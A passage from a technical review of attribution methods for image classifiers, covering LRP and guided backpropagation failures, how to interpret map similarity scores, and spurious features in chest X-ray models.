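A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem matters only if convergence is fast. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the channel numbers of VGG-16. For non-negative matrices, the columns approached one another exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they were identical up to rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

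For trained networks, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It replaces the relevance at a high layer $k$ with two random vectors and compares the results at a lower layer $l$:

$$\cos\big(r_l(x \mid r_k = v_1),\; r_l(x \mid r_k = v_2)\big), \qquad v_1, v_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $r_l$ is the relevance arriving at layer $l$. A value of 1 means the relevance no longer depends on which vector the method started from. The team used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images.

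Every method measured except DeepLIFT and basic LRP reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The $z^+$-rule was among the fastest to do so, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. These results explain why the same methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one.

For convolutional layers, the measure compares the channels at each position separately, so even when its value is 1, one region of the map can become brighter and another darker. This happened with a composite form of LRP that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed its maps mostly by rescaling whole regions, while the fine detail inside each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the image, because the last convolutional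 layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions and a few overlapping filters cover most of it.

Letting some negative relevance through does not always prevent the maps from converging. The general LRP rule multiplies positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$. With the common setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the maps still converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, they converged less on VGG-16 but were noisier, and they still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

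### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image, keeps positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ apart but allows each to turn into the other. For the positive part, the rule for a linear layer is

$$r_l^+ = M_{>0} \odot \big( W^{+T} r_{l+1}^+ + W^{-T} r_{l+1}^- \big)$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights, and $M_{>0}$ selects the neurons whose activation is higher than it was for the reference image. In the second term, negative relevance passes through a negative weight and becomes positive. A corresponding rule turns positive relevance into negative.

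To test whether this mixing prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it and left the rest of the method unchanged. Positive relevance then passed only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative ones. The positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain is a product of non-positive matrices, which become non-negative when multiplied in pairs. According to the theory, both chains should therefore converge, and the altered DeepLIFT was one of the fastest methods to do so. This is better evidence for the theory than a comparison of different methods, which vary in many ways at once.

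### Other accounts of the same failure

Supporters of LRP have often cited Deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust it. The decomposition applies a first-order Taylor approximation to each layer in turn, around a nearby "root point" that the user chooses. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found that it reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points are locally constant, and that it can justify any map if they vary with the input. In a small network, many root points also lay outside the region where the approximation is valid. The theory therefore gives no assurance that a $z^+$ map is faithful. Arras and colleagues had claimed in 2022 that the method's explanations do not suffer from the reported problems. Sixt and Landgraf also repeated that study and took it as an example of how hard it is to judge explanations empirically.

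*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) offers a different explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomization. It proves that LRP scores stay within limits that do not depend on the size of the weights. Under the $z^+$-rule, for example, doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles every contribution to it, so the shares stay the same. If the relevance at the output adds up to 1, the map's scores do too.

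This explains why rescaling the weights does not affect LRP, but randomization also changes the pattern of the weights. Two maps whose scores both add up to 1 can highlight opposite corners of an image. The limits are also very loose when negative relevance is allowed. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive scores in a 16-layer network could add up to $2^{31}$, or about two billion. The rank-1 theorem is the better explanation because it concerns the direction of the relevance vector, which determines where a map is bright.

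### Guided backpropagation as a copy of the input

Guided backpropagation fails for another reason. Its extra ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed it together with deconvolution in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that deconvolution differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. Deconvolution passes back any positive signal, even through a unit that was inactive in the forward pass, whereas guided backpropagation also requires the unit to have been active.

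Suppose a small patch of an image is the vector (1, 0) and four filters respond to it: (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2). The signals coming back to these filters are +1, −1, −1 and +1 for class A, and the signs are reversed for class B. Each method adds up the filters, weighted by the signals it lets through.

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |

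The gradients for the two classes are opposites and look nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative signals, and the result points roughly towards the patch for both classes. All four filters responded to the patch, so each points partly towards it. With only positive signals, this shared part adds up, while the differences between the filters tend to cancel.

Nie and colleagues proved this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random weights. If the weights of a filter $w$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then for a patch $y$

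$$E\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

On average, the filters that respond to a patch point exactly towards it. Summing over all patches therefore gives approximately the input image, whichever logit is used. In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals cancel on average and leave noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this network, because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch, and the average over all random filters is zero. If the network has a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, deconvolution mostly selects active filters and starts to copy the image too.

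Guided backpropagation copies the input image well only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In experiments with random weights, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise, because every unit had to respond to the whole image. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters did.

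### What training changes

Trained filters point in only some directions. Many in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of plain background may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map for a trained network as a partial copy of the input. Training determines which parts of the input appear in the map, but those parts are nearly the same for every class.

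Their theoretical argument for this last point is weak. They compared the weights into two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found similar distributions, and inferred that both neurons would produce nearly the same map. But two neurons can have the same distribution of weights and still connect to different features. An experiment supports the conclusion more directly. With trained convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. In another experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

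The convolutional weights did affect the map. With entirely random weights, the VGG-16 map reproduced every fine detail of the image, whereas the trained network removed much of the background. Randomizing only the first layer blurred the map. These results conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation maps stay the same however far down the network the weights are randomized. Sixt and colleagues could not reproduce that finding either, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the early layers.

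Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the last layer did not change the guided backpropagation map, so the failure at the top of the network remains. The method does depend on the weights in the early layers, but a viewer can easily miss this because the map looks like the picture whether or not those weights are changed.

### Why Grad-CAM needs the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM uses the true gradient, so neither of these mechanisms affects it. Its weakness is that it averages the gradient over positions. Suppose an early channel detects fur and has an activation of 1 on both a cat and a dog in the same picture. The gradient of the cat logit might be +3 on the cat and −1 on the dog, and the gradient of the dog logit might be the reverse. Both average to 1, so Grad-CAM produces the map (1, 1) for either class. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position would give (3, −1)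 for the cat class and (−1, 3) for the dog class.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes the same limit in terms of patterns. After the gradients are averaged, each feature map can contribute only its own pattern of positive and negative values, or the inverse of that pattern if its weight is negative. The target class affects how these patterns are mixed, but not which parts of each pattern are included.

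At the last convolutional layer, this matters less because the channels respond to more specific features. Rebuffi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations at different depths and found that accuracy generally rose towards the output. It also matters less in ResNet-50 because the network averages the last feature maps over all positions before classifying them. This makes the gradient the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing.

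Grad-CAM's accuracy in the pointing game drops steeply at earlier layers. On ResNet-50 with PASCAL VOC images, the map's highest point fell on the target object 90.3 per cent of the time at the best layer, and 82.3 per cent on the difficult images. At most earlier layers, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which scores 69.6 per cent on all images and 42.4 per cent on the difficult ones. A user who moves Grad-CAM to an earlier layer to get a sharper map may therefore lose the information about the class.

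### Maps as a record of the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to use a single theory to explain guided backpropagation, LRP and RectGrad, which keeps only the largest contributions at each ReLU. In their view, these maps show the input information that the network uses to reach its decision, and users have misread them as scoring pixels for or against a class.

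The theory measures alignment, the cosine similarity between a map $R$ and the image $x$:

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

All these methods remove terms from the backward signal in a way that increases its inner product with the activations of the layer below. For guided backpropagation, this inner product is the sum of $z_i R_i$ over all active units, where $z_i$ is the value that unit $i$ received in the forward pass and $R_i$ is the signal it received in the backward pass. Every $z_i$ is positive, so removing the negative $R_i$ can only raise the sum.

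Zheng and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. The first shows that the map approaches the image if there are many hidden units whose random weights favour no direction. An earlier proof by Nie and colleagues required normally distributed weights and covered only guided backpropagation. The second theorem applies when the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. It shows that a backward signal that already matches the hidden activations gives a map at least as close to the image as a random signal does. In a deep network, alignment at one layer should therefore improve alignment at the next, which the paper calls a cascade.

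Random weights at the top do not disrupt this cascade, which would explain why the maps survive randomization. The theory also explains why these methods do well in occlusion tests. A pixel with a high score has activated many neurons, so covering it is likely to change the output, whatever the target class. On VGG-16, alignment did increase as more layers used the modified rules, but it was clearly weaker in the trained network than in the random one, partly because trained weight vectors vary more in length and are further from being at right angles to one another. The theorems therefore fit random networks better than the trained ones that people want to explain.

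### Where the theories disagree

Zheng and colleagues tested their theory against three earlier ones. The first test varied the distribution of the random weights. Weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, gave about the same alignment as normally distributed weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory of Nie and colleagues, whose proof assumes a normal distribution. But the proof shows only that a normal distribution is sufficient, so results from other distributions don't contradict it. Uniform weights should also do fairly well under the new theory. For the patch (2, 1), the average responding filter would point along (2.75, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the patch. The large gap in the experiment may therefore have another cause.

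In the second test, the researchers removed weights at the top of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, although Zheng and colleagues say the rank-1 theory predicts no change. But Sixt and colleagues make a narrower claim. They expect slower, partly local convergence in convolutional layers, and their theorem excludes matrices with columns at right angles. Removing most of the weights leaves few positions where relevance can start and reduces the overlap between columns. The result shows that the top layers can matter after a drastic change, but it does not refute the theorem.

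The third test addressed the argument by Binder, Weber and colleagues that large activations dominate a network's output even after randomization. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of those above zero. The two maps differed when the pass started from lower layers, but both approached the original map when it started from higher layers, so activation size cannot be the whole explanation. The rank-1 theorem also predicts this convergence for the $z^+$-rule, because the starting vector no longer matters after enough layers.

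For LRP, the two theories are compatible. The rank-1 theorem shows that all classes end up with the same pattern but does not describe it, and the alignment theory predicts that the pattern will resemble the input. Unlike the rank-1 theorem, the alignment theory also covers guided backpropagation.

The theorems show only that the maps reflect what activates the neurons, so the paper goes too far in reading them as "information used". A later layer may ignore that information or subtract it. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, LRP highlighted the watermark about as strongly when the network had no reason to rely on it as when it did. "Information that reached the network's neurons" would be a safer description, and it would also explain why the map is the same for every class.

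Zheng and colleagues suggest checking whether a map contains sufficient information by feeding it back into the network as an image. They score the map by comparing the evidence for the original decision before and after, with a score of 1 meaning no change. For guided backpropagation maps from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the scores formed one group above zero and another below, and the network made fewer mistakes on images in the upper group. The test could help flag unreliable predictions, but a low score is ambiguous. It may mean that the map lacks information the network needs, or only that the network cannot handle an image so unlike the photographs it was trained on.

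## How to read a similarity near one, near zero or below zero

A method that ignores the target class produces nearly identical maps for two different classes, so their similarity is close to 1. But a faithful method can also score close to 1 if the two classes share their evidence, and a method that produces only noise scores close to zero. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how the software handled signs, which output the maps explain, and how the same method scores when nothing relevant has changed.

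### Scores near one

Insensitivity is the obvious cause of a score near 1, but the network can cause one too. Suppose that the gradient of each of two logits consists of a part $s$ that both classes share and a part of its own. If these parts are all at right angles and the two separate parts have the same length $d$, the cosine similarity of the gradients is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + d^2}$$

If the shared part is twice as long as the separate ones, the similarity is 0.8, and a faithful map of the gradient has to reproduce it. Two breeds of terrier could easily be related this way. Löffler and colleagues add that the classifier may have failed to learn the right features for the classes. Comparing the two logits over many images helps separate these causes. If the logits rise and fall together, the network hardly distinguishes the classes. If they don't and the maps still match, the method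 is probably at fault.

Taking absolute values can make a completely reversed map score as a perfect match, as in the four-pixel example. This step is easy to overlook because it is often the default. Captum, a library of attribution methods, returns absolute gradients unless the user turns the option off. The gradient method in PyHealth, a library for medical machine learning, takes absolute values and keeps the largest one across the colour channels. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.common* shows the same default in TorchRay, another attribution library.

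Repeating the comparison with signed maps reveals a sign reversal that unsigned maps hide. This check doesn't work for NormGrad, whose maps have no signs. Rebuffi and colleagues state in their NormGrad preprint that the basic version gives the same map whether the aim is to raise or lower the training loss. For a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlights both animals when the target is the cat.

### Scores near zero

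When two classes have nothing in common, a sensitive method should give a correlation of zero. Binder and colleagues showed that noise also gives a correlation of zero.

The similarity between two Grad-CAM maps can also reach zero when the final ReLU leaves one of them almost empty. In a photograph of a corgi, few positions support the class "black widow spider", so the ReLU may remove most of the spider map.

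Suppose the corgi map highlights 49 of the 196 cells in a 14 by 14 grid, the spider map highlights one cell, and all highlighted cells within a map have the same score. The correlation is 0.12 if the spider map's cell lies inside the corgi's region and −0.04 if it lies outside. Both values are close to zero, although the spider map highlights part of the corgi only in the first case.

If the ReLU sets every value to zero, the map is constant and its correlation with any other map is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. Rounding can have the same effect on a gradient map of a probability, because the gradient contains the probability as a factor and 16-bit arithmetic rounds numbers far below $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero.

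How the analyst handles undefined scores can change the result. If 400 of 1,000 images have a blank map and the others average −0.3, the mean is −0.3 with the blank maps left out and −0.18 with them counted as zero. It is safer to report the number of undefined scores separately.

A distance between maps is always defined, but blank maps distort it too. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, some pairs of deep Taylor maps had a distance of zero, including pairs for two classes with negative logits. Since a negative logit often gave a blank map in that study, some of these zero distances may have come from comparing two blank maps.

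### Controls that give the scale a top and a bottom

The simplest control is to compute the map for the same class twice. Methods such as SmoothGrad and RISE use random numbers, so the two maps differ slightly, and their similarity is the highest score one can expect after changing the class. If each map is a stable pattern plus independent noise, a classical correction for Pearson correlation estimates the similarity of the stable patterns:

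$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\, r_{bb}}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the maps for classes $a$ and $b$, and $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are the correlations between repeated maps of the same class. Suppose $r_{ab}$ is 0.30. If $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are both 0.95, the corrected value is 0.32 and the method responds to the class. If they are both 0.32, the corrected value is 0.94 and the low $r_{ab}$ came almost entirely from noise.

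Rerunning the plain gradient doesn't help, because it always gives the same map for the same image and network. One can instead add noise to the image, too faint to see or to affect the prediction. If this noise changes the map as much as a new target class does, a low similarity between the maps for two classes is not evidence of class sensitivity.

Comparing random maps shows what score to expect from unrelated maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps in 2018, the correlation of edge directions averaged 0.078 for maps with uniformly distributed scores but −0.001 for normally distributed ones, so the baseline for this measure depends on the type of noise. For a map with large blank areas, a suitable control is the same map with its cells shuffled, because shuffling keeps the number of blank cells.

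The size of the grid determines how far a single score can stray from zero by chance. For two unrelated maps with $n$ independent positions, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The correlation between two unrelated maps varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 for maps of 224 by 224 independent pixels and 0.07 for a 14 by 14 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image adds no independent positions, and neighbouring cells usually have similar values, which widens the spread. A similarity of −0.1 between Grad-CAM maps for one image may therefore be chance, while an average of −0.1 over 1,000 images is not.

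A second random seed provides a different baseline for each kind of test. In the weight randomization test, one can compare the maps from two sets of random weights. If these maps are as similar to each other as the trained network's map is to a random one, nothing specific to the trained network has survived. Sundararajan and Taly's value of 0.4 for integrated gradients is a baseline of this kind. In the class sensitivity test, one can retrain the network with a new seed and compare the two networks' maps for the same class. If changing the seed alters the map as much as changing the class does, the difference between classes may be due to chance in training.

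### Scores below zero

Rebuffi and colleagues prefer a score of zero and read negative scores as opposition the network has learned. Li and colleagues treat a lower correlation as better, so by their standard −0.5 is better than zero. Löffler and colleagues multiply the average similarity by −1, so a positive score in their results means the maps are opposed.

Rebuffi and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but the arithmetic of the output layer can also produce negative scores. The calculations below use the cosine similarity of signed gradient maps, which equals their Pearson correlation if each map has a mean of zero.

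With two classes, the softmax probabilities add up to 1, so

$$P_1 + P_2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla P_1 = -\nabla P_2$$

In a two-class softmax classifier, the gradient maps for the two class probabilities are exact opposites, so their similarity is −1 whatever the network has learned. Taking the absolute values of the maps first makes it +1. Neither score measures how good the attribution method is. The gradients of the two logits need not be opposite, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

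With more classes, a weaker constraint is likely. The training signals at the logits, $P_c$ minus 1 for the correct class and $P_c$ for every other, always add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. As a result, the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$ of the $K$ logits tend to add up to nearly zero. If they add up to exactly zero and all have length $r$, then

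$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 = K r^2 + K(K-1)\, r^2\, \bar{c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{c} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of classes. It is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is −0.001, so this constraint cannot explain a clearly negative average there, although individual pairs can be far from the average.

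### Explaining the loss instead of the logit

Maps computed from the training loss produce much stronger opposition. The cross-entropy loss for target class $t$ is $L_t = -\log P_t$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_t = \sum_k P_k\, g_k - g_t$$

Let $a$ be the most likely class, with a probability close to 1, and $b$ the least likely. For $b$, the sum is approximately $g_a$, so the gradient is $g_a - g_b$. The map for the spider thus contains the corgi's gradient at full strength. For $a$, the two $g_a$ terms nearly cancel. If $q_k = P_k/(1 - P_a)$ is class $k$'s share of the remaining probability, what is left is

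$$\nabla L_a = (1 - P_a)\Big(\sum_{k \neq a} q_k\, g_k - g_a\Big)$$

The corgi's gradient appears here with the opposite sign. Now suppose that the logit gradients all have the same length and are at right angles, so that the network has learned no opposition at all. The share $q_b$ is practically zero, and the cosine similarity of the two loss gradients is

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + \sum_{k \neq a} q_k^2}}$$

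If a single class holds all the remaining probability, this equals −0.5. If many classes share it evenly, the value approaches $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. For normally distributed scores, the corresponding Spearman correlations are about −0.48 and −0.69.

This kind of opposition depends on the network's confidence. If the top class has probability $p$ and many other classes share the rest evenly, the similarity is approximately $-p/\sqrt{1+p^2}$, which is −0.45 for $p = 0.5$ and −0.67 for $p = 0.9$. A similarity that becomes more negative as confidence rises is a reason to check whether the code computes the maps from the loss rather than the logits. Recomputing them from the logits shows whether the loss caused the negative values.

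Maps of the softmax probability behave like maps of the loss. Because $\nabla P_t = -P_t \nabla L_t$, switching from loss to probability reverses and rescales both maps without changing their cosine similarity. The medical software PyHealth computes maps from the probability of the predicted class, while MONAI, a medical imaging library, uses the highest logit by default. PyHealth also takes absolute values, which for normally distributed scores would turn a correlation of −0.5 into +0.22 and one of −0.71 into +0.46, even though the logit gradients are unrelated.

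Rebuffi and colleagues include the loss in the framework from which they derive NormGrad, but NormGrad ignores signs. They used TorchRay for the other methods, and by default it starts the backward pass with a 1 at the target class and zeros elsewhere. This gives the gradient of the target class's logit unless the model ends in a softmax, and the standard PyTorch VGG16 does not. The negative scores for Grad-CAM and the related methods therefore very probably come from logits, so the loss calculation does not explain them.

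### Opposition that comes from the choice of classes

Choosing the classes with the highest and lowest logits can also make the maps opposed. For example, a layer might have two channels with activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) at three positions, and the logit gradient might be (2, 1) at every position for one class and (1, −2) for the other. The gradients are at right angles, so the classes are unrelated, but gradient times activation, summed over channels, gives (3, 6, 9) and (−1, −2, −3), which have a correlation of −1. All three positions contain the same mixture of features in different strengths. This mixture raises one logit and lowers the other, so the position with the strongest activations has the highest value in one map and the lowest in the other.

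A network with random weights and 1,000 outputs will usually have some strongly positive and some strongly negative logits for any image. Choosing the classes with the highest and lowest logits could therefore give a negative score even before training. Running the test on an untrained network would show how much of the negative score comes from this choice. The choice affects the gradient summed over channels less directly, because that gradient does not include the activations, so its negative score is somewhat better evidence of learned opposition.

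Maps without negative values can still have a negative correlation if they highlight different places. If two maps each highlight a separate fifth of the image at uniform strength, their correlation is −0.25, because they overlap less than chance would predict. Overlap at the chance level would give a correlation of zero. Li and colleagues found this pattern in methods that alter the input, such as occlusion, whose maps for the most and least likely class highlighted complementary regions. This is reasonable for a class-sensitive method, but it does not prove that the network treats evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

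### Sign flips

A map can get a low similarity score because its sign has reversed, even though it still highlights the same details. If a method has converged to rank 1, changing the network's last layer can only rescale the map or reverse its sign. Sixt and colleagues observed reversals in deep Taylor decomposition and in the form of LRP that ignores negative contributions. One of their examples also shows a reversal in PatternAttribution, which is designed to separate signal from noise in each layer's input.

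Sixt and colleagues also scored the inverted map and kept the higher SSIM, so that such flips would not count as sensitivity. For a correlation, this is the same as taking the absolute value of the score. This is appropriate in the weight randomization test, which checks whether the pattern survives. In the class sensitivity test it can hide a correct result, because a two-class model's probability maps are supposed to be opposites.

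The starting value of the backward pass can determine the sign of the correlation. If a converged method explains one class with a positive logit and another with a negative logit, the correlation between the two maps is +1 when both backward passes start with 1, but −1 when each starts with the value of its logit. If half the images in a sample score +1 and the other half −1, the average is zero, which looks like an ideal result. The problem is visible in the average absolute correlation, which is 1, and in a histogram of the individual scores.

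### Models with independent outputs

Chest X-ray models often have a separate sigmoid output for each finding, because a patient can have several at once. The sigmoid function turns a single logit into a probability, $P_c = 1/(1 + e^{-S_c})$, without reference to the other logits. The gradient of this probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\,(1 - P_c)\, g_c$$

In a model that treats each finding separately, the gradient of a finding's probability points in the same direction as the gradient of its logit. If the logit gradients of two findings are at right angles, their probability maps therefore have a similarity of zero, compared with −0.5 to −0.71 for a confident softmax model. Maps of the loss also have a similarity of zero, because the usual loss for these models treats each finding separately too.

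The training signals of independent outputs need not add up to zero, so their average similarity need not be negative and may well be positive. If several findings depend partly on whether the lungs look abnormal, their gradients share a component. When the shared component has the same length as each separate one, the similarity is 0.5. A faithful method should then score 0.5, and a reader who expects zero would wrongly judge it insensitive.

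The least likely finding is also not an alternative to the most likely one the way "spider" is an alternative to "corgi". A better comparison uses X-rays with two findings in different places, such as an enlarged heart and a collapsed area at the top of one lung. If the maps for both findings highlight the same region, the method or the model has failed to distinguish the two.

If a model has a single sigmoid output for "disease", the probability maps for "disease" and "no disease" are exact opposites, as in a softmax model with two classes.

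### Why SSIM and correlation need separate scales

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and others, 2022) treats SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. To support these reference values, it reports that pairs of random images score below 0.00023 and pairs of natural images below 0.005. These comparisons show that 0.3 is far above chance for such images, but they don't establish where moderate similarity should begin or provide a baseline for mostly blank maps.

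The two maps that each highlight a separate fifth of the picture are both blank in the remaining three fifths, where windows score 1. Nearly all other windows score close to zero, so the average SSIM is about 0.6. By the reference values this is moderate similarity, although the highlighted areas do not overlap. The correlation is −0.25, and the cosine similarity, which does not subtract the averages, is zero.

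SSIM can also misrepresent a sign reversal. Suppose the scores in a window average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reversing their signs makes two factors in the SSIM formula negative, the one that compares averages and the one that compares patterns, so their product is positive. With the usual constants, the window and its negative have an SSIM of 0.91. If the software first converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, the same pair has an SSIM of −0.55. The signed correlation is −1 in both cases.

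No formula can convert between SSIM and correlation, so a threshold for SSIM does not carry over to correlation. Anyone comparing published scores also needs to know the scale of the maps and how the software treated signs.

### Scores, causes and controls

The ranges in the table refer to correlation or cosine similarity. SSIM needs its own baseline from unrelated maps with similar blank areas.

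| Score | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | The method ignores the class | Use a picture with two different objects and map each one |
| Near 1 | The classes share their evidence, or the model has not learned to separate them | Compare the two logits over many images |
| Near 1 | Absolute values hide a reversal | Recompute with signs |
| Near 1 | Both maps are blank in the same places | Leave out the shared blank areas |
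| Near 0 | The method responds to the class | Check that repeated maps of the same class agree closely |
| Near 0 | Noise | Repeat with the same class, using a new method seed or a faintly altered image |
| Near 0 | One map is almost empty | Count the positions that are not zero |
| Near 0 on average | Some images score +1 and others −1 | Plot the individual scores and average their absolute values |
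| Undefined | One map is constant | Report the number of such images separately |
| Below 0 | Two-class probabilities, or maps of the loss or a softmax probability | Recompute from the logits |
| Below 0 | The chosen classes have logits at opposite extremes | Run the same test on an untrained network |
| Below 0 | The maps highlight separate regions | Compare their overlap with that of shuffled maps |
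| Below 0 | A converged method has reversed its sign | Start both backward passes with 1 |
| Below 0 | The network has learned opposed evidence | Rule out the other causes, then retrain with a second seed |

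## How spurious features in medical images mislead the reader of a map

Maps from a method that passes the randomization and class sensitivity tests can still mislead a radiologist. A map may be unfaithful to the model, for instance by highlighting the lungs when the classifier relied on a printed label in the corner of the X-ray. A radiologist may also draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful map. Suppose a classifier detects a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain lies on the same side of the chest as the collapse, so a faithful map highlights roughly the right place, and a radiologist could easily conclude that the model has recognized the collapse. A better attribution method can correct an unfaithful map, but in this case it would still highlight the drain.

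### How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong feature

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any feature that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the disease. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that networks tend to use simple features over complex ones when both are available. Test images often share the spurious feature, so test accuracy stays high.

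Chest X-rays contain many simple spurious features. Technicians place a metal letter, the laterality marker, beside the patient to show left or right, and its style differs between hospitals. Scanners differ in contrast and in the text they print on the image. The word "portable" on an image often means the patient was too ill to travel to the radiology department.

Such features are valuable to a classifier when a disease is more common in one place than another. For an image $x$ from hospital $h$, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of disease $D$ as

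$$\log\frac{P(D \mid x, h)}{P(\bar{D} \mid x, h)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid D, h)}{P(x \mid \bar{D}, h)} + \log\frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(\bar{D} \mid h)}$$

where $\bar{D}$ means that the patient does not have the disease. The last term depends only on the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 per cent did. The odds differ by a factor of about 43, so a network that recognizes the hospital can add about 3.8 to the logit for every Mount Sinai patient without examining the lungs.

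Chest drains are a harder case because doctors at many hospitals use them. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier that relies on drains might do well at other hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who do not yet have a drain.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external testing. They measured performance by AUROC, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

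The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when they were tested separately. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. Recognizing the hospital helps only when a test set mixes hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the mixed set.

The study's attribution maps explain a different network, which the team had trained to recognize the hospital. This network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The maps divided each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent probability. The published examples highlight the metal marker only because the team subtracted the scores for the other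 hospitals and the average over the image to bring out the strongest regions.

These maps show that a network can recognize the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray, but not what the pneumonia network used. Delzer and Bender nevertheless describe its reliance on hospital-specific markers as an established finding.

The team found another spurious feature without using maps. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The researchers discovered how the network could tell the X-rays apart only by looking through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text.

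The best evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
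| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

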